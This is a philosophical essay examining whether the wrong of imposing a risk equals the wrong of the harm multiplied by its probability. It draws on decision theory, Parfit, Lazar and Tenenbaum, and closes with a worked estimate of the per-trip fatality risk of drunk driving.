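# Risking harm and causing it: does the wrong of a risk scale with its probability?

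## What the proportional view says

According to the proportional view, the wrong of risking a harm equals the wrong of causing it multiplied by the probability of causing it. Taking a one-in-a-thousand risk of killing someone is therefore a thousandth as wrong as killing them. The view is a simple answer to the question of how wrong an act is when it might or might not harm someone. For example, most people think a drunk driver does wrong even if he will probably get home without hitting anybody, but it is harder to say how wrong.

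Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, describes a game of Russian roulette in which the player loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at the head of someone asleep and pulls the trigger. The chamber turns out to be empty, and the sleeper never learns what happened. Philosophers call an act that gives someone else a chance of harm a risk imposition, and this one is pure because it causes neither injury nor fear. Smith still finds the signs of a serious wrong: no amount of pleasure could justify the act, a bystander would have been justified in using even extreme force to stop it, and the player may deserve severe punishment.

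If the revolver has six chambers, the sleeper had one chance in six of dying. Did the player commit a sixth of a killing?

On the proportional view, someone who points a six-chamber revolver with one randomly placed bullet at a sleeping person and pulls the trigger once does exactly one sixth of the wrong of killing. If killing is 600 units of wrong, one pull of the trigger is 100 units with one bullet, 200 with two, and 600 with all six chambers full. Six people who each do this once with one bullet, to six different sleepers, together do as much wrong as one killer, although about one time in three all six sleepers will be unharmed.

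### Expected harm and expected utility

The multiplication comes from decision theory. The expected harm of an act is the sum of its possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy 1997) uses this sum to measure how much worse off a person becomes by bearing a risk. A 10-unit harm at a probability of 0.1 burdens her as much as a 100-unit harm at 0.01, or a 1-unit harm for certain. If she faces a 0.1 chance of a 10-unit harm and a 0.1 chance of a 20-unit harm, and cannot suffer both, her burden is 1 + 2 = 3 units. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) notes that professional risk analysts often use the word "risk" for the product of harm and probability itself.

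Expected utility extends the sum to good outcomes as well as bad ones. Each outcome gets a number, its utility, which is higher the more reason there is to bring it about, and the expected utility of an act is the average of these numbers weighted by probability. In an example from Parfit's *What We Together Do* (1988), an act has a 50 per cent chance of saving twenty people and a 20 per cent risk of causing five deaths, so its expected value is 10 − 1 = 9 lives saved.

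The same sum yields the figure for Russian roulette. Give a killing a utility of −600 and a harmless outcome a utility of 0:

(1/6 × −600) + (5/6 × 0) = −100

The proportional answer depends on the zero in the second term, which assumes that pulling the trigger and harming no one is morally no worse than never having picked up the gun. Many deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong for reasons other than their results, would deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives a general form of this objection, that someone who recklessly endangers another person may have violated her rights, or failed to treat her as an end in herself, even if luck keeps her safe. Orthodox expected utility theory cannot accommodate this objection, because it assumes that an outcome's utility does not depend on its probability or on what else might have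 happened.

Calling one wrong a sixth of another also assumes that wrongs can be measured on a scale with a true zero, like the scale for weight but unlike Celsius. Most people can rank wrongs, and would put murder above manslaughter, but a ranking is not enough to support fractions. One way to supply the scale would be to ask how much good an act must do before it becomes permissible. One wrong would then be a sixth of another if a sixth of the good would justify it. This works only if some amount of good could justify the killing, so anyone who thinks no amount could would need to define the fraction another way.

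### Judging an act before its outcome is known

The standard reply to the objection that probability is irrelevant because the sleeper is unhurt comes from a case that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor skin complaint and has three drugs to choose from. Drug A will very probably relieve the condition without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

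Jill ought to prescribe drug A, even though a fully informed doctor would certainly reject it and pick the cure. So the right choice cannot be the drug with the best actual result. It also cannot be the drug most likely to have the best result, because B and C each have an even chance of that and A has none. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the calculation, John's death has a utility of −100, a complete cure +100 and a partial cure +90. Drugs B and C then each have an expected utility of 0, and drug A has 90.

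Parfit reached the same conclusion with a flood in a mine. The trapped men are equally likely to be in either of two shafts. Closing the first gate saves ten of them if they are in shaft A and nobody if they are in shaft B; closing the second does the reverse; closing the third saves nine wherever they are. Closing the third gate is right, even though closing one of the other two would certainly save more men. Hansson adds the case of an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge that has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing under a single heavy load. The bridge holds. If only actual results counted, she would have acted rightly, which few people would accept.

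These cases make it very hard to leave probability out of moral judgement, but they give only limited support for multiplying it exactly by seriousness. With the numbers above, drug A would still be the better choice even if John's death counted for nothing, since half of 100 is only 50. The case shows that probability and seriousness both matter, but many other ways of combining them would also favour drug A.

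Jill's predicament also shows that "wrong" needs a standard of judgement. Parfit distinguished three in *On What Matters* (quoted in The Philosophers' Magazine). An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing the agent's beliefs were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing the agent believed what the evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true. (In 1988 he had used "subjectively right" for the evidence-based standard.) Philosophers dispute whether these are three meanings of "wrong" or one meaning applied to three bodies of information.

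On the proportional view, the choice of standard determines p, the probability of harm. If the standard is all the facts about the revolver, including whether a bullet is under the hammer, then p is 0 or 1, leaving aside some theories of objective chance. The risk would then be either as wrong as killing or not wrong at all. The probability can be 1/6 only relative to someone's beliefs or evidence. These usually agree, since the player loaded one chamber and knows that he did. They differ if he watched the bullet go in but has somehow convinced himself that the gun is a toy, in which case p is 0 by his beliefs and 1/6 by his evidence.

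Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, judges such cases by what the agent believed. In his example, Allie, a demolition worker in central London, hears what any normal person would take for a human cry from the building she is about to destroy, but she sincerely believes it is a bushbaby. Lazar calls this very stupid, but he thinks the gravity of what she does depends on the probability she actually assigned, provided she is sincere and sane, because a probability she never considered reveals nothing about her attitude to the people she endangers. A lawyer would probably worry that this rewards carelessness.

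### Four things that might scale

To say that a wrong is "a sixth as bad" may mean several things, and writers on risk do not always say which they have in mind. Probability might affect:

- the strength of the reason against the act, which the agent should weigh before acting
- the gravity of the wrong, meaning how serious it is
- the blame that the agent deserves
- the punishment that the agent deserves

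None of these is the same as permissibility. An act is either permissible or not, so its permissibility cannot shrink by a sixth and can only switch at some threshold. An act is a pro tanto wrong if there is a weighty moral reason against it, which other reasons may outweigh. Speeding through a town is a pro tanto wrong because it endangers people, but it may still be right if the driver is taking a critically injured passenger to a nearby hospital.

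In McCarthy's account, the strength of the reason against an act depends partly on the burden on the person exposed, which is the harm discounted by its probability. The greater the burden, the more good the act must do to be permissible. But he allows that an intention to expose someone to danger may make an act harder to justify than the same danger merely foreseen, which is how he would explain why low-risk Russian roulette seems worse than an equally dangerous drive in the country. So part of the reason against an act may not scale with p, even though the burden does.

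Lazar distinguishes how grave a wrong is from how blameworthy the agent is. In one of his cases, Allie thinks it 80 per cent likely that someone is in the building; in another, 1 per cent. In both she goes ahead and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. Lazar argues that the first killing is the graver wrong, even though the death is the same. If someone had secretly given Allie a drug that made her reckless, Lazar thinks the wrong to Bruce would be just as grave, but Allie would probably be blameless. Conversely, if she goes ahead believing the building is probably occupied, when there was in fact no prospect of anyone being there, she is blameworthy but has wronged no one.

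Someone could therefore accept that the gravity of a wrong is proportional to the probability of harm but deny that blame is. A player who does not care whether the sleeper lives is arguably just as callous with one bullet in the gun as with two, so if blame depends on how callous he is, adding the second bullet does not double it. Parfit tied blame to what the agent had reason to believe, so on his view Hitler's parents deserve none for having a child. This makes probability relevant to blame, but blame need not be proportional to it. Punishment raises further questions, including whether a player whose gun goes off deserves more than one whose gun does not, which is the problem of moral luck.

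Even if the proportional view is only about how serious a wrong is, it can hold for one kind of uncertainty and fail for another. Lazar thinks that an act's wrongfulness is roughly proportional to the probability that it will harm someone. Suppose instead that the uncertainty is about whether the victim is innocent, as when a man on a roof with a long dark object may be a sniper or a photographer. Lazar thinks the wrong of killing him then increases at a growing rate as his innocence becomes more likely.

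### Rival shapes

Moral rules against acts that are sure to cause harm leave open how to treat acts that only might cause it. Many non-consequentialists believe in constraints, which are moral rules against a type of act, such as killing, that hold even when breaking them would prevent more acts of the same type. "Do not kill" plainly forbids shooting the sleeper with a full cylinder, but it is much less clear what it implies when only one chamber in six is loaded. Hansson's causal dilution problem is the general question of how a theory's verdicts on acts with known outcomes should extend to acts with probabilistic mixtures of those outcomes. The proportional view is one solution. The table compares it with three others, where H is the wrong of causing the harm and p is the probability of the harm. The figures assume an H of 600, a threshold t of one in a thousand, and a fixed wrong F of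 50.

| Shape | Wrong of imposing the risk | At p = 1/6 | At p = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | pH | 100 | 0.0006 |
| Zero below a threshold | 0 if p is below t; at least pH otherwise | 100 or more | 0 |
| The same wrong at any p | H whenever p is above 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Fixed wrong plus pH | F + pH | 150 | 50.0006 |

All four are consistent with a modest principle that almost nobody would give up, that extra risk never makes an act better. In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) illustrates it with a truck driver who wants to take a short cut across farmland where children too small for him to see from the cab may be playing. If it is wrong for him to cross on an ordinary day, it cannot become permissible in July because the school holidays have put more children in the fields. Tenenbaum accepts the principle but denies that multiplication follows from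 it. He is right, because the principle is compatible with a straight line, a step, a flat line or a curve that steepens.

Lazar finds it clear that a player whose victim survives has wronged him more gravely if the gun held three bullets than if it held one. (He notes that Parfit thought the number of bullets made no difference where the victim dies.) If the judgement about survivors is sound, it counts against the flat line, which gives the same figure for both, but it fits both the proportional view and a fixed wrong plus pH. On the proportional view, three bullets are exactly three times as bad as one, 300 against 100. With the fixed wrong added, they are a little over twice as bad, 350 against 150, and it seems doubtful that anyone's intuitions are precise enough to distinguish the two ratios. A defender of the fixed wrong must also define H as only the part of a killing's wrong that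 comes from the death. At certainty the formula gives F + H, so if H were the whole wrong of a killing, the formula would overstate that wrong by F.

The threshold shape has a different problem. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that anyone who ignores possibilities below some probability is indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. With the threshold in the table, a one-in-two-thousand chance of killing someone would be no worse than a one-in-a-billion chance. Below the threshold, the severity of the harm makes no difference either, so a risk of a bruise and an equal risk of death both count as zero.

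At p = 1/6, the figures in the table are within a factor of six of one another, if the threshold view assigns no more than H. At one in a million, they range from zero to the full wrong of a killing, and most risks that people impose on each other are small. *Duty and Doubt* gives the example of driving to the shops for chocolate, which exposes everyone along the road to a low risk of serious harm for a trivial gain. The flat line would make that drive as wrong as a killing. The fixed wrong would make it a third as bad as pulling the trigger on the sleeper, unless something limits the fixed wrong to acts like Russian roulette. The proportional view makes the drive a very small wrong, which a bar of chocolate might conceivably outweigh.

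## Arguments for multiplying harm by probability

Intuitions about cases are too coarse to show whether the wrong of a risk rises linearly with its probability, so anyone who holds the proportional view needs a more general argument for multiplying harm by probability. There are four main arguments, and decision theorists rely most on the one that starts from axioms.

### The axioms of expected utility

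The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. A rational person's preferences obey certain axioms.
2. If someone's preferences obey the axioms, it is possible to represent her as assigning probabilities to events and utilities to outcomes, and as preferring whatever has the higher expected utility.
3. If it is possible to represent her in this way, she really does have those probabilities and utilities.
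4. So anyone who fails to prefer the option with the higher expected utility violates at least one axiom of rational preference.

The moral version is about what someone ought to choose instead of what she prefers.

According to one of the axioms, continuity, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose that in A the sleeper is unharmed, in B she loses a hand, and in C she dies. Continuity implies that, at some probability, risking her death is exactly as bad a choice as certainly causing her to lose the hand. Continuity therefore rules out harms so terrible that any chance of them outweighs any lesser harm.

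Another axiom is the sure-thing principle. If you cannot influence an event, and you ought to choose an option both supposing that the event happens and supposing that it does not, then you ought to choose that option. A doctor who should prescribe the same drug whether or not her patient has a certain allergy does not need to test for it first. This trivial-sounding principle conflicts with most theories that allow a chooser to care about the overall spread of a gamble's possible results as well as about each result.

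A representation theorem is a mathematical proof of the second premise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a famous one in 1944 for lotteries with stated probabilities, and Leonard Savage later derived the probabilities themselves from preferences. Suppose the sleeper's death has a utility of −600 and her being unharmed has a utility of 0. If choosing to make her lose a hand for certain is exactly as bad as choosing a one-in-ten risk of killing her, the loss of the hand gets −60. Because the utilities are derived from comparisons with gambles, a one-in-ten risk of death has a tenth of the disutility of death by construction.

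This makes choiceworthiness, the strength of the case for choosing an act, linear in probability, but it does not show that the gravity of a wrong is linear too. An outcome that is twice as choiceworthy by some independent measure need not have twice the utility (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, entry on moral uncertainty).

Suppose we had an independent measure of gravity, on which killing the sleeper scores 600. The axioms allow disutility to be the square of gravity, which would give killing her a disutility of 360,000. A one-in-six risk of killing her would then have a disutility of 60,000, the same as a certain wrong with a gravity of about 245. Someone could therefore obey every axiom and still treat one pull of the trigger as just as bad a choice as that wrong, whereas on the proportional view it is only as bad as a certain wrong with a gravity of 100.

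Deontologists who multiply by probability may be multiplying reasons rather than wrongs. *Deontological decision theory and the grounds of subjective permissibility* distinguishes minimising expected wrongness, which needs a scale of wrongs, from weighing the reasons for and against an act by their probability, which doesn't. It favours weighing reasons.

The premises are also open to doubt. Critics of the third point out that the same preferences can also fit a description on which the person has incoherent degrees of belief and does not maximise expected utility, so it is unclear why the flattering description should be the true one. The first premise is a problem for deontologists in particular. Tenenbaum notes that many of them accept all three of these claims:

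- You may skip dinner to save one person.
- You may go to dinner instead of saving two people (presumably at some cost to yourself).
- You may not save one person instead of two.

If "you may do either" means that two options have equal utility, then dinner has the same utility as saving one and the same utility as saving two. Saving one and saving two must then have equal utility, which contradicts the third claim. Lazar makes a similar point in *Duty and Doubt* and concludes that deontologists cannot derive expected utility from a representation theorem. He adds that the axioms require little more than consistency, which even a moral monster can achieve.

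### The long run

An older argument appeals to the long run. According to the laws of large numbers, the average harm in a long series of similar, independent risks will very probably be close to the expected harm of each. Someone who always minimises expected harm will therefore almost certainly cause less harm over the series than someone who follows a different rule. If we ought to follow the rule that causes the least harm, we ought to multiply each possible harm by its probability.

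This argument is quite persuasive for large institutions. If an agency approves a million projects, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone, it will almost certainly cause between 900 and 1,100 deaths, so it should plan for about a thousand. But someone who faces only one such choice in their life will probably kill nobody, whatever rule they follow.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem of unrepeated choices and two others. One is that real risks are often not independent. If one course of antibiotics fails, for example, the next is more likely to fail too. The other is that the laws of large numbers make a result close to the average overwhelmingly probable, but not certain. Tenenbaum adds that a few exceptions to the rule hardly affect the long run, so the argument does not explain why someone must follow it on any particular occasion.

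His main reply is that the argument assumes the point of morality is to minimize violations. Deontologists who believe in constraints deny this, since they think the point of the rule against killing cannot simply be to make killings rarer. Showing that multiplying harm by probability makes killings rarer therefore gives them no reason to think the rule itself works by multiplication. Lazar agrees, and discards the long-run argument in *Duty and Doubt*.

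I think this reply succeeds against the long-run argument for the proportional view, but it doesn't make expected deaths irrelevant. Most deontologists also care about how many people die, and when an ambulance driver must choose between two routes that endanger pedestrians, fewer expected deaths on one route is surely a reason to prefer it. But that reason for choosing a route doesn't establish how gravely the driver wrongs a pedestrian who gets home safely.

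### Equal shares

Suppose that a million people each run an independent one-in-a-million risk of killing a different person. This suggests an argument about the wrong itself:

1. The expected number of deaths is one, so together the million people do the wrong of one killing.
2. Their acts are alike, so each does an equal wrong.
3. The wrong they do together is the sum of the wrongs they do separately.
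4. So each does a millionth of the wrong of a killing.

The first premise counts the group's wrong as one killing, but one death is only the average. There is about a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies, a 37 per cent chance that exactly one person dies, and a 26 per cent chance that two or more do. Counting the wrong as one killing because of that average assumes that wrongs scale with expected harm, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

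*On expected utility, part 2* suggests an argument that doesn't depend on repeating the gamble. In its example, you draw one ball from an urn of a hundred numbered balls. If you draw ball 1, you save a thousand people, including Bob; otherwise you save nobody. Saving Bob on ball 2 instead would be no better or worse, since the two balls are equally likely. The same goes for everyone else, so you can keep moving people until each ball saves ten of them. A 1 per cent chance of saving a thousand people is therefore as good as certainly saving ten.

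The same argument works for harm. Suppose someone assigns each of six sleeping people a different number on a die, rolls it, and kills the person whose number comes up. Exactly one person will die, and each of the six faces a one-in-six risk. If the roll is as wrong as one killing, and this wrong divides equally among the six risks, each risk accounts for a sixth of the wrong of a killing.

This version no longer needs an average, but it still needs the third premise. Someone who thinks that exposing a person to risk carries a fixed wrong of its own would say that the roller killed one person and also gambled with five other lives. With a fixed wrong of 50 added to each risk, the six risks come to 900 units, while killing one person with certainty comes to 650. This view is consistent, so the argument from shares will persuade only people who already think that the five survivors add nothing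 to the wrong.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives a different reason to be suspicious of shares. Suppose four people are about to save a hundred lives, and you could either join them, which would make no difference, or save ten other people by yourself. You should obviously save the ten, even though your share of the hundred would be twenty if you joined. Parfit concludes that we should look at the difference an act makes rather than the agent's share of what the group achieves.

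The proportional view can still be defended. When the million risks are independent, each person adds a millionth of an expected death, so each person's share of the expected harm equals the difference they make to it. The two differ when a harm has more than one sufficient cause. In another of Parfit's cases, X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. X's shot makes no difference given what Y does, but X's share would be half a killing. Neither figure seems right for someone most people would call a murderer, and Parfit says that X and Y act wrongly because they kill the victim together.

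Adding also has a limit when there is only one potential victim. If someone pulls the trigger on the same sleeper six times, spinning the cylinder before each pull, the probability that she dies is

1 − (5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.67

and not 1. The six chances do not add up to certainty because she can die only once. Judged before the game starts, the first pull has a 1/6 chance of killing her, but the second has only a 5/36 chance, since she may already be dead. On the proportional view the six pulls are then worth 100 units, 83, 69 and so on down to 40, for a total of about 399.

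But if we judge each pull as it happens, each one made while she is alive counts as 100. If she survives all six, the total is 600, the same as for murdering her. The two methods give the same total on average, because the player can expect to make about four pulls while she is alive, but they give different totals for this game. So a defender of the proportional view has to specify whether it applies to a whole plan or to each of its steps.

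I find it more natural to judge the plan here. Tenenbaum compares firing six guns at Mary, each with one bullet in six chambers, with firing a single gun that has four bullets in six chambers. The probability of killing her is about 67 per cent either way, and he thinks it makes no difference whether the shooter takes the risk in one step or several. Repetition may raise other problems too. Lazar's *Anton's Game* (2016) uses a repeated choice to explore the shortcomings of simple expected value, including how it deals with sunk costs and with independent reasons against imposing risks.

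### Small chances and large numbers

Parfit's own argument for taking probabilities seriously began as a reply to philosophers who thought that utilitarians should ignore very tiny chances, and so had no reason to vote. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, uses an estimate that one vote in a US presidential election has a one-in-100-million chance of changing the result. There were about 200 million Americans at the time. If the better candidate's victory would benefit the average American by b, and voting costs c, the expected value of voting is

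(200 million × b) / 100 million − c = 2b − c

This is positive whenever b is more than half of c. A voter who rounded the chance down to zero would get the wrong answer, however large b was.

Parfit then turns to the risk of killing people. He allows that it may make no sense to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but few of us would say this about a nuclear engineer who has the same chance of killing a million. In *Reasons and Persons* he also considers repeated risks. Suppose that each component of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. With a hundred reactors and a thousand such components in each (my numbers), the risk would be taken a million times in ten days, giving about a 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe.

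Parfit argues that it would be wrong to ignore a tiny chance when it threatens very many people or recurs very many times. But the chance is the same size in the cases where we do ignore it. So tiny chances count for something, and we can usually neglect them only because so little is at stake. He concludes that when the numbers are large, we should take each tiny chance to be "just what it is" and include it in the calculation.

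This seems to me a strong argument against a fixed threshold. A defender of thresholds could reply that the threshold falls as the stakes rise, so that a one-in-a-million risk is negligible for one death but not for a million deaths. But if the threshold falls in exact proportion to the number of deaths, the defender is already multiplying harm by probability and only adding a cut-off for the product.

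Barrington also argues against thresholds. Boris and Doris are military commanders who each want to test a missile, and they ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.003. Boris's missile has a 0.004 chance of going astray and killing 100 civilians. Doris's has the same chance of going astray, but it would hit one of two buildings, killing either 99 civilians or 101, with a probability of 0.002 each. Boris must therefore consider his risk while Doris can ignore both of hers, although the danger is practically identical. Applying the threshold to the total probability of killing any civilian would fix this case. But defenders of thresholds would still need a principled way to group outcomes in every other case, and Lazar doubts that there is one.

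None of this shows that the wrong of a risk must be proportional to its probability. Every small chance would also count if the wrong were a fixed amount plus pH, or if a risk p of death counted as p^0.9 of a death. On the second view, a one-in-a-million risk counts as about four millionths of a death, so a million such risks to different people count as about four deaths, although we would expect only one. That looks like a mistake if the total should match the expected number of deaths. But the claim that it should is the adding assumption from the argument about shares, and rejecting thresholds does not establish it.

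### Whether anything more than monotonicity follows

Tenenbaum argues that the evidence supports only monotonicity, the principle that more risk is never better. He is arguing against what he calls the multiplicative model, on which the rightness of an act depends on a function of the product of the probabilities and values assigned to the same possibilities. He defines the model very broadly, so that the values could measure the seriousness of duties instead of the goodness of outcomes. It even includes absolute duties that apply only above a threshold, if the threshold varies with the seriousness of the duty. The proportional view is more specific because it equates the wrong with the product itself. It is also about how grave a wrong is, whereas Tenenbaum is mainly interested in what is permissible.

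He grants that probability makes a difference. Suppose his truck driver is carrying food to a famine, and it is harvest time, when the farm strictly forbids children to play in the fields. The driver may then be required to take the short cut, and he is certainly no less required to take it if the famine gets worse. From these judgements we can infer only the direction in which the danger to the children and the need for food affect what he should do, not a smooth curve along which the two exactly balance.

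Tenenbaum also doubts that a deontologist can say what the product represents. If lying is wrong because it expresses disrespect, taking a 10 per cent chance of lying might express a tenth of the disrespect, none of it, or a great deal. Nothing in the theory requires the disrespect to be proportional to the risk.

In Tenenbaum's main case against continuity, you can save yourself by shooting an attacker, but a bystander is running from the west towards the path of the bullet, and you will very likely hit her. Suppose you may impose trivial risks on bystanders in self-defence but may not seriously endanger them. Shooting is then wrong. Aiming a millimetre further east would still stop the attacker and make hitting the bystander very slightly less likely. Tenenbaum finds it plausible that this cannot make the shot permissible, and that in general a very small difference in risk never turns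 a wrong act into a permissible one. Continuity implies that such a difference sometimes does, because at some point the danger to the bystander must exactly balance your reason to defend yourself.

If moving the aim one millimetre east can never make the shot permissible, then moving it a metre, a millimetre at a time, cannot either, even if the bystander would then be perfectly safe. Tenenbaum is aware of this problem and suggests that the boundary is vague, so there may be no fact about exactly where permissibility begins. But a defender of multiplication can say the same about the point of balance. Continuity is also consistent with much of the intuition, since it implies that a clearly wrong shot stays wrong if the risk changes by a small enough amount. How small depends on how close the shot is to the boundary.

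A better answer for the proportional view is that the gravity of a risk need not jump when its permissibility does. Suppose that self-defence justifies at most 60 units of wrong, or a 10 per cent risk of killing. Reducing the risk from 10.01 to 9.99 per cent would make the shot permissible but reduce the wrong by only 0.12 units. If that sudden change in permissibility is implausible, the problem is the sharp limit, and multiplying harm by probability could still be correct.

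In Tenenbaum's other case, three people are drowning in the left bay and three in the right, and you can go to only one. Your chance of arriving in time is 0.98 if you go right and 0.97 if you go left. He thinks you may flip a coin to give each group a fair chance, even though going right saves more lives in expectation (2.94 against 2.91).

A defender of multiplication might say that these values are too close for the difference to matter. But Tenenbaum thinks using the coin would be just as permissible with twenty people in each bay, when the gap is 0.2 lives. With a hundred in each bay, the gap would be a whole life. One could instead call two values roughly equal when their ratio is close to one, but 10,200 and 10,100 have almost exactly the same ratio as 0.98 and 0.97. By that standard, it might be permissible to save 10,100 people when you could certainly have saved 10,200.

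I think the defender should appeal to fairness instead. With three people in each bay, flipping the coin results in an average of 0.015 more deaths than going right, but it gives the three on the left a chance they would otherwise lack. With a hundred in each bay, it results in an average of half a death more, but it gives a hundred people that chance. If the value of a fair chance grows with the number of people who receive it, then the expected harm and the benefit rise together. This would explain why the number of people makes no difference to whether you may flip the coin, without any change to how the probabilities count.

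This is an instance of a general strategy that Lazar defends in *Duty and Doubt*. He starts from Graham Oddie and Peter Milne's argument that an extra 0.01 of probability should matter equally whether it raises a risk from 0.1 to 0.11 or from 0.9 to 0.91. Lazar thinks this only asserts its conclusion, so he offers his own argument. In an expected utility, the probability represents what we have reason to believe and the utility represents what matters. Changing the utilities can produce any verdict that adjusting the probabilities can, and considerations such as fairness and respect are about what matters, so they belong in the utilities.

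Tenenbaum would probably reply that this makes multiplication too easy to defend. He accepts that someone ingenious enough could find a mathematical function to match almost any set of verdicts, but he thinks a more elaborate function is less likely to explain why the acts are wrong. Lazar's strategy need not be elaborate, and it seems to give the right explanation in the rescue case.

Lazar thinks that breaching some duties is objectively worse the more probable the breach was when the agent acted, because taking a bigger risk shows more disrespect. This is awkward for the proportional view. He can include the extra wrong in the utilities and still multiply by p, but then the wrong he multiplies also varies with p. If killing the sleeper is a wrong of 600 when her death was certain but only 480 when the chance was one in six, then one pull of the trigger comes to 80 units, less than the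 100 that strict proportionality would give.

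## Drunk driving as a worked example

In Russian roulette, we can find the probability of killing by counting the chambers. For a drunk driver, we have to estimate it before we can apply the proportional view. Economists' work on fatal crashes suggests that we should expect about one death of another person for every million ten-mile drunk drives home. Official US figures suggest about one for every 27,000, but the reasons for this higher estimate have little to do with how many people die.

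### Inferring the risk from fatal crashes

Drunk drivers in fatal crashes are fairly easy to count, but those who get home safely are much harder. Both numbers are needed to estimate how dangerous drunk driving is. If drunk drivers are in 30 per cent of fatal crashes, they are far more dangerous if they make up 3 per cent of traffic than if they make up 20 per cent. Surveys are a poor way to estimate that share because, as Tefft and Dunn (2020) point out in *The Excess Mortality Risk and Prevalence of Drinking-and-Driving in the United States*, people under-report behaviour that is illegal and embarrassing, and tend to opt out of random samples.

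Levitt and Porter (2001), in *How Dangerous Are Drinking Drivers?*, did without the count of drivers by comparing how many fatal two-car crashes involved two drinking drivers, one drinking driver and one sober one, or two sober drivers.

Suppose one driver in ten is drunk, drunk and sober drivers mix at random, and each fatal crash results from one driver's error. Of every 100 meetings between two cars, 1 is between two drunk drivers, 18 are between a drunk driver and a sober one, and 81 are between two sober drivers. If alcohol made no difference, fatal crashes would occur in the same proportions. If drunk drivers are instead 13 times as likely to make a fatal error, a meeting of two drunk drivers is 13 times as likely to end in a fatal crash as a meeting of two sober ones, and a mixed meeting is 7 times as likely, because 7 is the average of 13 and 1. Fatal crashes then occur in the proportions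 13 to 126 to 81.

Let D, M and S be the numbers of crashes with two drunk drivers, a mixed pair and two sober drivers, and let r be the relative risk of a drunk driver. Then

M² / (D × S) = r + 2 + 1/r

| Share of drivers who are drunk | r | D | M | S | M² / (D × S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 81 | 4 |
| 1 in 10 | 13 | 13 | 126 | 81 | 15.1 |
| 1 in 5 | 13 | 13 | 56 | 16 | 15.1 |

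Doubling the share of drunk drivers changes the mix of crashes but leaves the ratio in the last column alone. So a researcher who knows only the mix of crashes can work out r. (The equation has two solutions, here 13 and 1/13, and Levitt and Porter assume that drinking does not make people safer drivers.)

Random mixing is the assumption most likely to fail. If drunk drivers crowd onto the same few roads when the bars close, they will crash into each other more often than random mixing predicts. Those extra crashes lower the ratio, so r is probably an underestimate of how dangerous drunk drivers are.

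Levitt and Porter used data on US crashes between 1983 and 1993, according to *Drunken Driving Costs and Risk Measured More Accurately by Economists* (2001), a press release from the NSF, the US science agency that funded the work. Police officers judged who had been drinking, and the usual legal limit was then a blood alcohol concentration of 0.10 per cent. Levitt and Porter found that drivers who had been drinking were 7 times as likely as sober drivers to cause a fatal crash, and that legally drunk drivers were 13 times as likely. Levitt told HealthDay (2001) that a drunk driver who drives five miles puts others at as much risk as a sober driver who drives 65 miles.

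Dunn and Tefft (2020), in *Replicating the Levitt and Porter estimates of drunk driving*, defend the method as cheap and robust to misreporting, but say that other researchers have largely ignored it, partly because the results are difficult to replicate.

### From cents per mile to deaths per trip

Levitt and Porter also put a price on the danger. They valued each life at $3 million. This is a value of a statistical life, the sum that regulators use for one expected death prevented. On this basis, each mile that a legally drunk driver travels costs other people at least 30 cents. Dividing by the value of a life gives the expected number of deaths:

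$0.30 / $3,000,000 = 1 / 10,000,000 per mile

For a ten-mile trip, that is one in a million. Levitt put the chance of a fatal crash at about one in 5 million per mile, which is twice the per-mile rate used here but presumably includes crashes that kill only the drunk driver.

Levitt and Porter also calculated that, at the arrest rates of the time, a fine of $8,000 per arrest would make drunk drivers pay for the harm they could expect to cause. At 30 cents a mile, this works out at one arrest for every 27,000 miles driven drunk, or about 2,700 ten-mile trips. The trip on which a driver is arrested accounts for only $3 of the fine. The other $7,997 covers trips that ended without an arrest, many of them made by other drivers.

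### An estimate from official figures

According to NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026), a fact sheet from the US road safety agency, 11,904 people died in 2024 in crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 per cent or higher. That is now the legal limit in every state except Utah, where it is 0.05. Of those who died, 7,247 were the drunk drivers, 1,483 were their passengers, 1,858 were in other vehicles, and 1,316 were pedestrians, cyclists and others on the road. The deaths other than the drunk drivers' own came to 4,657.

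For the number of trips, the US public health agency, the CDC, relies on a survey that asks people how often in the past 30 days they have driven "when you've had perhaps too much to drink". The latest estimate is 125 million trips a year, although the survey is older than the crash data. Dividing deaths by trips gives

4,657 / 125,000,000 ≈ 1 / 27,000

This is 37 times as high as one in a million. Nearly all of the difference comes from the number of trips. Harms (2002), in *New study by economist Levitt determines risks of fatal crashes*, reports Levitt and Porter's estimate that drinking and driving costs at least $9 billion a year in total. At $3 million per death, that is 3,000 deaths, close to the 3,174 people outside drunk drivers' own cars who were killed in those drivers' crashes in 2024. But the NSF press release also gives a cost of 16 cents a mile for all drivers who had been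 drinking, drunk or not. At that rate, $9 billion corresponds to 56 billion miles, or 5.6 billion ten-mile trips, which is 45 times as many as people admit to in the survey.

Some of this gap is real, since many people who have had one beer would truthfully say they had not had too much. But someone over the limit may also say he has not had too much, because he feels fine or doesn't want to confess to a crime. Tefft and Dunn argue that if surveys miss drunk trips, any risk per trip that researchers calculate from them will be too high.

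Leaving out passengers makes a smaller difference, reducing the estimate from one in 27,000 to one in 39,000. There might be a reason to leave out adults who knew their driver was drunk, since they arguably accepted some of the risk. But 117 of the 221 children under 15 who died in these crashes were also riding with a drunk driver.

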